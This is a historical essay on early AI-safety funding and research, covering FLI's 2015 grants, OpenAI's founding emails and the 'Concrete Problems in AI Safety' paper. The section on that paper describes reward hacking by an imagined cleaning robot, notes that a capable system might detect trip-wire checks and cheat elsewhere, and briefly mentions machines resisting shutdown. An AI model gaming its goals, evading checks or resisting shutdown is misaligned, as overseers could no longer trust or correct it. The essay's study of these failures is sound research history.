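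Musk was already worried about AI before the conference. He had compared it to nuclear weapons in August 2014, five months before the researchers signed their open letter. The conference probably did determine when he gave money and to whom, because it provided a list of research projects, an organisation willing to distribute the money, and enough respected names to make the gift look less eccentric.

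The sum was large for this field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey by the charity evaluator then incubating Open Philanthropy, puts the budgets of MIRI and FHI at about $1 million a year each, so Musk had promised enough to fund both for five years. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI opened the grant competition to applicants worldwide on 22 January. The gift is the conference's best-documented result, but it funded research by people who applied for grants and did not oblige any lab to do anything.

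### Changed opinions and missing commitments

People who were there remember the conference as a turning point. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), Soares recalls getting off the plane ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines are dangerous, and finding the atmosphere "electric". Conn claims that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety beforehand and that essentially everyone at the conference had signed the letter by the end. FHI was pleased to see its kind of research gain "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". CSER's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote more cautiously in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the conference might prove a pivotal moment.

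All four wrote for organisations that had spent years trying to bring about this change of opinion, and three of those organisations depended on donors who would want to hear that it had worked. Participants from the labs and universities could have confirmed the change, but the meeting's rules kept their remarks private. Soares's account still has some value because he describes expecting hostility and had no obvious reason to invent that. He also admitted he was uncertain. Answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum later in 2015 as So8res, he credited much of the new interest to FLI and its conference, but said it might turn out to be "a nice fad while it lasted".

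The conference probably made the subject more respectable to discuss, at least among the people invited. The signatures support this, since the AAAI's president and many of its fellows signed a document that cites MIRI. Much less changed in jobs and budgets. The letter recommends "expanded research" without naming anyone who should do it or pay for it. The signatories acted as individuals and committed no company to hire a safety researcher, set aside computing power or publish results. The letter also doesn't mention the ethics and safety board that Google had promised DeepMind a year earlier, although DeepMind's founders and Google's chief lawyer were all in San Juan. Someone may have made a private promise there, and the conference's rules would have kept it private, but no lab has traced its safety team to one.

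In a later survey of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Coefficient Giving still judged the work being done to be well short of what it could be, despite the media attention. Some of the companies whose leaders signed never built a safety team. DeepMind did, from about 2016, but it had employed Orseau since September 2014. The priorities paper cites his work on how a machine should reason about a world that it is part of. Legg's long-standing fears explain DeepMind's hiring at least as well as the four-day conference does.

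The conference may have mattered more for OpenAI, which did not exist yet. Musk and Sutskever both attended, and they launched the lab together that December.

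## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research grants

After the Puerto Rico conference, FLI had $10 million from Elon Musk to give away and only volunteers to do the work. It decided to award about $6 million in a first round, through an open competition like those that government science agencies run. The competition opened in January 2015, and on 1 July FLI named 37 winners. By then Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000, its first grant for work on AI risk.

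The 2015 grants were the AI-risk community's first large attempt to build a research field. AI labs could not apply, so any effect on them had to come later, through the people and ideas the grants supported.

### The rules of the competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered money to researchers "in academic and other non-profit institutions" in its call for proposals, which it reprinted as *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). Applicants could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, or up to $1.5 million to set up a research centre on AI policy. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education.

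Projects had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time, though work on a present-day problem could qualify as a first step. It also wanted research that nobody else would fund, and warned applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from government science agencies or corporate research budgets.

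Daniel Dewey, the FHI researcher who helped FLI run the competition, told Fortune that much of the research at companies such as Google and Baidu went into improving performance (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*). He compared the field to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. Those engineers work at the same plant, but FLI was paying for safety research at universities while the companies developed the AI systems.

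The rules still allowed the grants to support researchers who might later join the labs. Winners could spend the money on salaries for students and postdoctoral researchers, and reviewers were to consider how a grant would affect the applicant's career.

### Two rounds of review

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gave applicants less than six weeks, until 1 March, to send a first proposal, which needed only a summary of a few hundred words, a CV and a rough budget. Nearly 300 people and teams applied. FLI's reviewers invited the best of them to submit a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced that 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight, would share about $7 million over three years.

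Open Philanthropy followed the grant process from the start because it thought good proposals might go unfunded. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers, who also joined FLI's review panel. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that Amodei argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and 10 did. Four of the ten won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew. Lempel and his colleagues believed, but were not certain, that none of the ten would have reached the second round without Amodei.

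If they were right, one adviser, Amodei, was responsible for about a tenth of the winning projects. Open Philanthropy did not name these four projects, so outsiders can't tell whether they were better than the ones they displaced.

In May Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to give at least $1 million. It decided the final amount at the panel's June meeting, where its representatives concentrated on the proposals that the extra money would affect. Open Philanthropy had considered a grant partly because it hoped FLI would let a potential funder take a larger part in the competition. FLI did so, and Open Philanthropy, which provided about a sixth of the money, got some say over how FLI spent the rest.

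### Why $6 million was hard to spend

The most practical problem was the schedule of Musk's donation. FLI had to spend the $6 million evenly, funding $2 million of research a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, and most wanted about the same amount each year. Open Philanthropy pointed out that FLI therefore could not commit the whole sum if it funded any project shorter than three years.

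Suppose the panel wants to fund one-year projects that cost $600,000 in total (an invented figure). That leaves $1.4 million of the first year's $2 million for three-year projects, which cost another $1.4 million in each of the next two years. Because no new projects replace the one-year ones, FLI has $600,000 left unspent in each of those years.

| Millions of dollars | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
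|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Musk's money only** | | | | |
| One-year projects | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Three-year projects | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Left over | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **With an extra $0.6 million** | | | | |
| One-year projects (extra money) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Three-year projects (Musk's money) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Left over | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a second donor without Musk's restriction pays for the one-year projects, all of Musk's money can go to three-year ones. In this example, $600,000 from the second donor lets FLI fund $1.8 million more research. Without the second donor, the leftover money would have gone unspent in 2015, though FLI might have used it in the later rounds it planned.

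Lempel also asked applicants to spread short projects over a longer period, so that each would need less of the first year's money. A one-year project costing $120,000 needs the full amount in the first year, but only $40,000 if the researcher does the same work over three years. Many applicants agreed. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without Lempel's work on the budgets.

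The schedule forced FLI to issue its three-year grants as a series of one-year grants. This made it harder for professors to plan and to get their universities to approve new staff, and nobody solved the problem. Three-year grants are useful for training doctoral students partly because the students can count on the money, so the change made FLI's grants less useful for the purpose most likely to produce future safety researchers.

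### What the 37 projects were

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes all 37 awards, which consist of 32 research projects, one policy centre, and four grants for conferences and education. The centre received $1.5 million and the four smaller grants totalled about $450,000, leaving about $5 million for the research projects, an average of roughly $160,000 each.

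Learning human preferences was the research subject closest to the worry about badly specified goals. If engineers can't write down what people want, a machine might be able to work it out by watching them.

Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goal from their behaviour. Russell proposed turning this into a cooperative game between a person and a machine, which may have quite different abilities. The machine also has to allow for human limits. For example, Russell wrote in his summary that it shouldn't conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they don't care about it.

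Owain Evans, at Oxford, worked on a related problem. Most methods for inferring preferences assumed that people plan perfectly, but people procrastinate and take slower routes than a navigation app would choose. A program that ignores this will wrongly infer that someone who puts off a tax return until midnight prefers to file at midnight. Evans proposed algorithms that would infer people's preferences even when they make such mistakes, and planned to check the results against what people said they preferred.

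Paul Christiano wanted a compromise between a system that asks permission for everything, which is slow, and one that pursues a goal unsupervised, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong. His system would do what its human operator would have done if consulted. He set out to study two problems with this approach. The system may predict the operator wrongly, and the task may be too complicated for the operator to judge without help.

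Some of the grants funded research on robustness. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed methods for a system to detect "unknown unknowns", features of the world that its designers never thought of, and then act cautiously or ask a person. Percy Liang's group at Stanford studied how to train systems that still work when conditions change, and how to detect when their assumptions stop being true. Brian Ziebart wanted prediction methods that become less certain in unfamiliar situations, where the usual methods tend to be overconfident. Several other projects were about proving that software is correct. André Platzer, for instance, extended a verification tool that he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

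Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on mobile robots that could answer questions about why they had done something, which would let people correct them.

FLI gave Benja Fallenstein of MIRI a grant for toy models of powerful AI systems, including a "corrigible" one, which would have no incentive to stop its programmers from fixing a mistake in its goals. FLI also funded AI Impacts, a project Katja Grace ran at MIRI on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow.

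Nick Bostrom received $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre, which was to develop policies on advanced AI for governments and industry leaders. Smaller grants funded Peter Asaro's work on who is liable when an autonomous machine does harm, Heather Roff's work on human control of weapons, and Michael Webb's work on taxation in an automated economy.

Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety of these projects because it didn't know which approach would work. But the projects had little in common, and only some trained people for the work an AI lab's safety team would do.

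### Missing deep learning and missing applicants

Open Philanthropy was happy with the round overall but published its complaints. The most important was that deep learning, the technique driving progress at the labs, was under-represented among the winners. Only two of the published project summaries mention it. Fuxin Li proposed to study why image-recognition networks fail when somebody changes a few pixels, and Kaj Sotala to study whether networks could learn moral concepts.

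Lempel and his colleagues thought small budgets might be part of the reason. FLI had told the finalists that it expected a much higher success rate for projects costing $250,000 than for those costing $500,000, and a higher rate still for those costing $100,000. It urged them by email to "do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". The application was long for the money on offer, and several people told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of withdrawing. Those applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask the people behind them why.

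The explanation is plausible, because deep-learning researchers had better offers than almost anyone else in computer science. In April 2017 Open Philanthropy noted that many of the three-year projects averaged about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A grant of that size could still be very useful to a small organisation, but it gave a well-funded laboratory less reason to change direction. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports a one-year FLI grant of $49,310, which together with $8,700 from FHI paid for a part-time researcher and a little extra.

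Some applicants were also unsure which research was eligible, or how to get their universities to accept FLI's 15% limit on overhead costs. Open Philanthropy concluded that it should have people from the relevant academic field check such messages before they went out in future. It also felt that FLI had not always told it about problems, because FLI was raising money from Open Philanthropy while advising it. FLI's estimate, based on a poll of reviewers, had led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong first-round proposals than it found when it read them.

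In 2017, Open Philanthropy added that it had become more worried about researchers who described their existing work as AI safety without trying to solve a new problem. Any funder offering money for a new subject faces this risk. A professor can get a grant by relabelling a project, and FLI gets a well-known name, but the grant doesn't change the research.

### Friends on both sides of the table

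Besides its staff's links to MIRI, Open Philanthropy disclosed ties to people who ran or entered the competition. Dewey was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy analyst who helped decide on the grant. Five applicants worked or had worked with FHI, where Beckstead was still a research associate. Two proposals came on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Beckstead was a trustee. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

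The largest award raises the same question, because the $1.5 million for a centre went to the director of FHI, where Dewey was a research fellow while he helped run the competition. At least seven of the winners, including Bostrom and Russell, had also been guests at the Puerto Rico conference.

None of this proves favouritism. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, most of the winners were academics with no obvious tie to the institutes, and Open Philanthropy thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor established safety researchers. But Open Philanthropy was judging a process it had taken part in, and FLI reviewed its account before publication. The 2017 review is also less independent because some of its judgements on the projects are Dewey's. He had helped to administer the projects and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

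### The results FLI and Open Philanthropy reported

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total awarded as $6.5 million, slightly less than the amount announced in July 2015. It lists 43 publications, some courses, and many workshops and talks, mostly from the first year. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended.

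These figures are generous. The 43 items include technical reports and working papers, and one is a report that Reykjavik University issued in 2013, two years before the competition. The events include talks that well-known professors would have given anyway, such as Dietterich's presidential address to the AAAI.

Some of the results were more substantial. Russell's project produced "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the interaction between a person and a machine as a cooperative game. Russell also taught a graduate course at Berkeley on "Human-Compatible AI" with Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan. In June 2016, Jacob Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang and others organised a workshop on reliable machine learning at a major conference, which brought safety questions to mainstream researchers.

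Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote one of the listed papers, "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. FLI supported the Oxford side of the collaboration, but DeepMind could not have applied for FLI funding.

Open Philanthropy was more cautious about what the grants had caused. Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine looked good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding directly, and he thought they probably would not have happened without the competition. He was less impressed by the six policy and strategy projects, some of which might well have gone ahead anyway. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without them. Dewey said he had not evaluated the projects in depth.

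Open Philanthropy judged its own contribution modest. When it decided to give money, about eight projects were below the cut-off, and a year later six of them were going fairly well. Some of the eight might have received grants without its help, if FLI had cut the others. Lempel thought the benefits justified the money but was less sure that they justified the time he had spent.

### Who went on to work at a lab

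FLI's account of the results gives people's affiliations only for 2016. At least three of the 37 lead investigators later did safety research at a lab. Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017. Ramana Kumar, whose grant paid for software to help a program reason about modified versions of itself, was working on safety at DeepMind by 2020. Long Ouyang was the first author on OpenAI's 2022 paper about InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

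Ouyang's 2015 project was about programs that take requests too literally. If asked for a word that starts with "a", such a program might return just "a". InstructGPT addressed a similar failing in a much more powerful system. The resemblance suggests that FLI picked a good topic, but it doesn't show that the grant led Ouyang to OpenAI. Christiano had been thinking about AI risk before he applied, so FLI supported him but did not recruit him to the subject.

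Among the students, Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT and Steinhardt at Berkeley. Dragan, who taught the Berkeley course with Russell in 2016, went to Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its work on safety and alignment.

Other future lab staff attended a colloquium that MIRI and FHI held in Berkeley in mid-2016, which FLI lists among the events it funded. Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna were there, and both soon worked on safety at DeepMind. Nisan Stiennon, then at Google, also attended, and was later the first author of a 2020 OpenAI paper on training a model to summarise text from human feedback. The colloquium may have introduced Leike and Krakovna to useful colleagues, but it did not make them safety researchers, since Leike was already at FHI and Krakovna was a founder of FLI.

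The timing also limits how much the grants could have contributed to the labs' first safety teams. Winners received their first money in September 2015, and the longest projects ran until August 2018. DeepMind was hiring safety researchers from about 2016, before a doctoral student who started on one of these grants could have finished, so the labs' first recruits had to be people who were already trained.

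The round mainly funded universities, as FLI had intended. It gave professors a reason to work on safety and students somewhere to study it, and it may have helped beyond the grants. Open Philanthropy learned that a programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and that Russell had argued for putting language like FLI's into one of the foundation's own calls for proposals, which also fund universities.

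The competition's closest connection to a lab may have been Amodei, one of its reviewers. Open Philanthropy thought its involvement might have increased his engagement with AI safety, but was not confident of this. He was working on safety at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy published that remark in April 2017.

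## OpenAI's founding and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a small group of researchers launched OpenAI as a non-profit lab on 11 December 2015. Musk later fell out with the others and sued. The case, Musk v. Altman, made public many of the emails they wrote while planning the lab. These emails are good evidence of how worries about AI risk got into OpenAI's design, because the founders wrote them before the lab had a reputation to protect. But the two sides chose which emails to publish, so the record has gaps.

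### What Altman proposed to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who still ran Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, for which he hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

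By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. Seven to ten people would set out to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, because a future in which many people had AI seemed the safest to Altman. More generally, safety "should be a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers could get rich from shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so their wealth would not depend on what they built.

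Moskovitz is the clearest link to the AI risk community, because he funded Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority three months earlier. He was also a billionaire technology founder, like Gates and Omidyar, so Altman may have wanted him for his money and standing. In any case, the group of five was no longer part of the plan by the autumn.

In an email on 20 November, Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who was leaving Google to lead the research, plus two outsiders they would elect later. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied that he wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator and doubted that a non-profit was the best structure, but he did not comment on the safety clause. OpenAI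 (2024) has published both messages.

OpenAI's founders could write their own rules, while DeepMind's founders had needed Google to agree to their Ethics Board. Altman's clause was weak because he did not define "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Somebody at the lab would have to recognise a dangerous system and bring it to the board, and most of the planned directors had a strong interest in the lab's success.

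Altman had a reason to emphasise safety to Musk, who had just given FLI $10 million. But he had published similar fears on his blog months before, so he was probably sincere as well. His proposals were about who would own the technology and who could release it. None of these 2015 emails contains a plan to hire safety researchers. In the drafts of the announcement's opening that they exchanged on 8 December, Altman and Musk promised to benefit humanity and spread AI widely, but did not mention safety.

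### The fear that DeepMind would win

Altman's first email already named Google as the competitor to beat, and the rivalry intensified. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counteroffers. The next day, the founders responded by raising each early researcher's salary by $100,000. Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

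In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that month, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success within two or three years was probably above 10%.

Musk has since told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough. If so, his fear of Google was partly a fear about safety, and the two motives are hard to separate. But the chief scientist of Google's DeepMind had ranked AI first among the century's dangers, and all three of DeepMind's founders had signed FLI's open letter. In the emails, Musk complained that one organisation, however careful, might control the most powerful AI.

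Many people in the AI risk community worried more about a machine that nobody could control than about a monopoly on AI. Starting another lab makes sense as a way to prevent a monopoly, but another well-funded competitor also gives everyone less time to make such a machine safe. They were also alarmed by what OpenAI said it would do with its research.

### The quarrel over openness

In an interview at the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether their work would empower any villain who used it. Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor. He expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

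Six days later Scott Alexander, a blogger prominent among LessWrong's readers, attacked this plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders were worrying about who would use a superhuman AI when nobody yet knew how to build one that anybody could use. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his system until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and works faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can still win if the best researchers join him and give him a long lead. But if he publishes his results as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the machine while Dr. Good is still testing.

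The argument depends on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the level of an animal to far beyond people so quickly that there is no period in which many similar AIs keep one another in check. The argument also depends on control being as hard as Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. Alexander granted that openness made most sense if progress was slow and control was easy. But he thought the harms it would prevent in that world, such as a corporate monopoly, were much milder than extinction, and that governments could deal with them.

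On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is withheld in the court papers sent Musk the essay and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised Alexander's argument fairly and conceded its main point, writing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

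The critics probably didn't persuade the founders to make this exception. In an email the previous June, Altman had planned a continuing discussion of what to open-source, and his November clause would have let the board hold back dangerous technology. The founders had been promising the public more openness than they intended. In March 2016 Brockman got Musk's approval for a more careful statement to Wired magazine, that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

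A year later, Amodei was still correcting some people's mistaken belief that OpenAI would build AGI without safety precautions and give everyone a copy. He did so in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for a careers charity in the effective altruism movement. The mistake was partly understandable, given what Altman had told Levy.

Krakovna (2016) acknowledged in *Clopen AI* that the AI risk community was divided about openness. Many people feared concentrated power as much as Musk did. Nick Bostrom distinguished between kinds of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016) recommended to programmers that May. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that sharing source code and scientific results could make the AI race so close that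 the winner had no time for safety measures. Another critic argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a close competitor made DeepMind itself more dangerous, and that OpenAI's publications would help less careful labs catch up. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that he wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects, and supported open-source AI as part of that.

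### Who wrote "Concrete Problems"

The dispute was about who should have powerful AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) addressed Alexander's other worry, how to build a system that does what its makers intend.

Four of the six authors worked at AI labs. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, and John Schulman was one of OpenAI's first researchers. The other two, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley, had been guests at the Puerto Rico conference the year before. Google Brain encouraged the authors to publish.

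The links to AI-risk funders were mostly personal. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He did not name them, but Amodei and Christiano were two, so the other two must have been among Olah, Steinhardt, Schulman and Mané.

Only Christiano reported outside funding. One of FLI's 2015 grants supported him, and he did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI and another organisation. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws heavily on one of his online essays in its section on supervising AI systems, the subject of his FLI project. This is the clearest case of the community's money funding an idea in the paper.

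Amodei traced his interest mainly to his work in industry. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he recalled speech recognisers that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented Americans but terribly on accents or background noise. He also mentioned Google's photo software, which had labelled black people as gorillas. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted to study the kinds of system that people were already building. His account is more credible because he gave it to FLI, which had good reason to welcome the news that Bostrom's book had converted him.

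### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and his co-authors wrote about accidents, which they defined as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Sometimes the designers give the robot the wrong goal. If they reward it only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase that stands in the way, which is a **negative side effect**. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage. A more general penalty might grow with the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. The robot would then have a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still avoids this, but standing still isn't always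 harmless, for example when the robot is holding something heavy.

A robot can also meet the literal terms of its goal by cheating, which the paper calls **reward hacking**. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one judged by how much bleach it uses can pour the bleach down the drain. One suggested defence is a trip wire, a weakness that designers plant so that they can catch a system exploiting it. The paper acknowledges that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

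In other cases the designers know what they want but can't practically check for it often enough. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but asking its owner about every object would make it impractical. **Scalable oversight** means getting good behaviour from a limited amount of checking. The proposed experiment gives a program its score on only 10% of its attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and measures whether it learns nearly as fast as a program that always sees its score. The program has to find more easily observed signs of success and learn when to trust them.

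Even a robot with the right goal can do harm while it is learning. It should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Researchers had already worked on this problem, **safe exploration**, more than on the others. Engineers often programmed in responses to known dangers, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too near the ground. This works only if they can foresee every danger.

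The last problem is **distributional shift**, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. A robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals might also use them in an office. It might be confident in this mistake, as Amodei's speech recognisers often were in theirs.

One remedy gives each training example *x* a weight of *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*, where *p₀(x)* is how common that input was in training and *p\*(x)* is how common it is in use. If an accent makes up 1% of the training recordings and 10% of the recordings in use, each accented training recording gets a weight of ten. This assumes that the same sounds correspond to the same words in both settings, which engineers can't test without correct transcripts from the new one. Weighting also can't help if the accent never appeared in training. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore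 also called for systems that could recognise when they couldn't handle an input reliably, and then ask for help or act cautiously.

### A worry that a lab could hire for

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" retained the AI-risk community's central concern, that a machine might be given a badly specified goal. Most of the paper's five problems have precursors in the community's writing. Stuart Armstrong of FHI had written about machines designed to have little impact, and MIRI had studied machines that seize control of their own reward.

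*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left out most of what had put machine-learning researchers off. It argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion unnecessarily speculative. It mentions only in passing the machine that resists being switched off, which is central to Bostrom's argument. It tied each problem to existing research and proposed an experiment that a few people could begin with the tools they had. This made it practically a list of projects, which a research manager could hire for more easily than the ideas in *Superintelligence*. According to OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), people were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, its software for testing learning programs.

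Amodei moved to OpenAI in July 2016, a month after the paper came out. He told Wiblin that he went because it had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. A year later OpenAI had about 55 staff. Its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third researcher about to start and more vacancies to fill. The team was small for a lab whose co-founder had wanted safety to be a first-class requirement, but most of the money from Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant of 2017 could not yet have reached OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano also published a paper with DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, on training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, which continued the work on scalable oversight.

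The community's institutions warmly welcomed the paper. Karnofsky recommended it to anyone who wanted to know what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund, and Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone. Both were close to the project: Karnofsky was a friend of four of its authors, and Krakovna had commented on a draft. MIRI's praise is more surprising, because the paper's authors had described MIRI's work as more philosophical than theirs and not much concerned with modern machine learning. MIRI's newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished, still called the paper "a very promising new AI safety research agenda".

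MIRI was then starting a machine-learning agenda of its own. Its researchers began from problems they expected in highly capable future systems, as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains, while Amodei's group began from existing systems. The difference reflected a disagreement about the danger. Amodei told Wiblin that AI could conceivably destroy humanity, but he disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome or that preventing it meant solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem. He thought it perhaps more likely than not that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire.

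Critics inside the community doubted that the translation had kept the most important part. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* raises the possibility that OpenAI and DeepMind were not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. Amodei answered that a wrong goal causes the same kind of failure in weak and strong systems, so researchers could learn from weak ones. His argument is reasonable for side effects and unfamiliar conditions but less convincing for reward hacking, where, as the trip-wire example suggests, a defence that works on a simple program may fail against one clever enough to notice it. Nobody could settle the question by experiment in 2016.

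Other critics thought the paper treated present-day problems too narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases and argues that the framework neglects important aspects of them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the paper's cleaning robot example to introduce AI safety, but adds a later list of problems that also covers monitoring AI systems and the security of the organisations and networks around them.

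## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a much broader offer. Open Philanthropy (2017) published the terms in March. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced the same terms.

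### A grant with few strings

The money was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including making its systems more capable, which was most of its work at the time. OpenAI had first asked about a grant restricted to safety research. Such a restriction only changes what a lab does if the grant is larger than what the lab would have spent on safety research anyway. Otherwise the lab can pay its existing safety researchers with the donor's money and spend its own money elsewhere.

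OpenAI could not have spent anything close to a restricted grant of $10 million a year on safety in 2017. It spent about $14.6 million on pay that year, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and had about 55 staff in the middle of the year, which is roughly $266,000 each. At that rate, its three-person safety team would have cost about $800,000 a year, and $10 million would have paid for about 37 safety researchers. Experiments would have added to the cost, but not nearly enough to use up the grant. Open Philanthropy could have made a smaller restricted grant, but it wanted a partnership with OpenAI and wrote that the case for the grant depended on that partnership.

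The filings for 2017 list five directors: Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Karnofsky and Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer. One vote in five gave Karnofsky considerable influence, though the other directors could outvote him. Open Philanthropy did not name the director who would oversee safety with him, but it was probably one of the other four.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for alignment research, "to the extent that there is promising work to be done", for serious study of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause, and for high-quality basic research. He also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI, which Open Philanthropy funded too. None of this obliged OpenAI to hire anybody. The grant gave Karnofsky a vote and regular chances to persuade people, and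 Open Philanthropy was betting that he could use them well.

### Why a lab, and why this one

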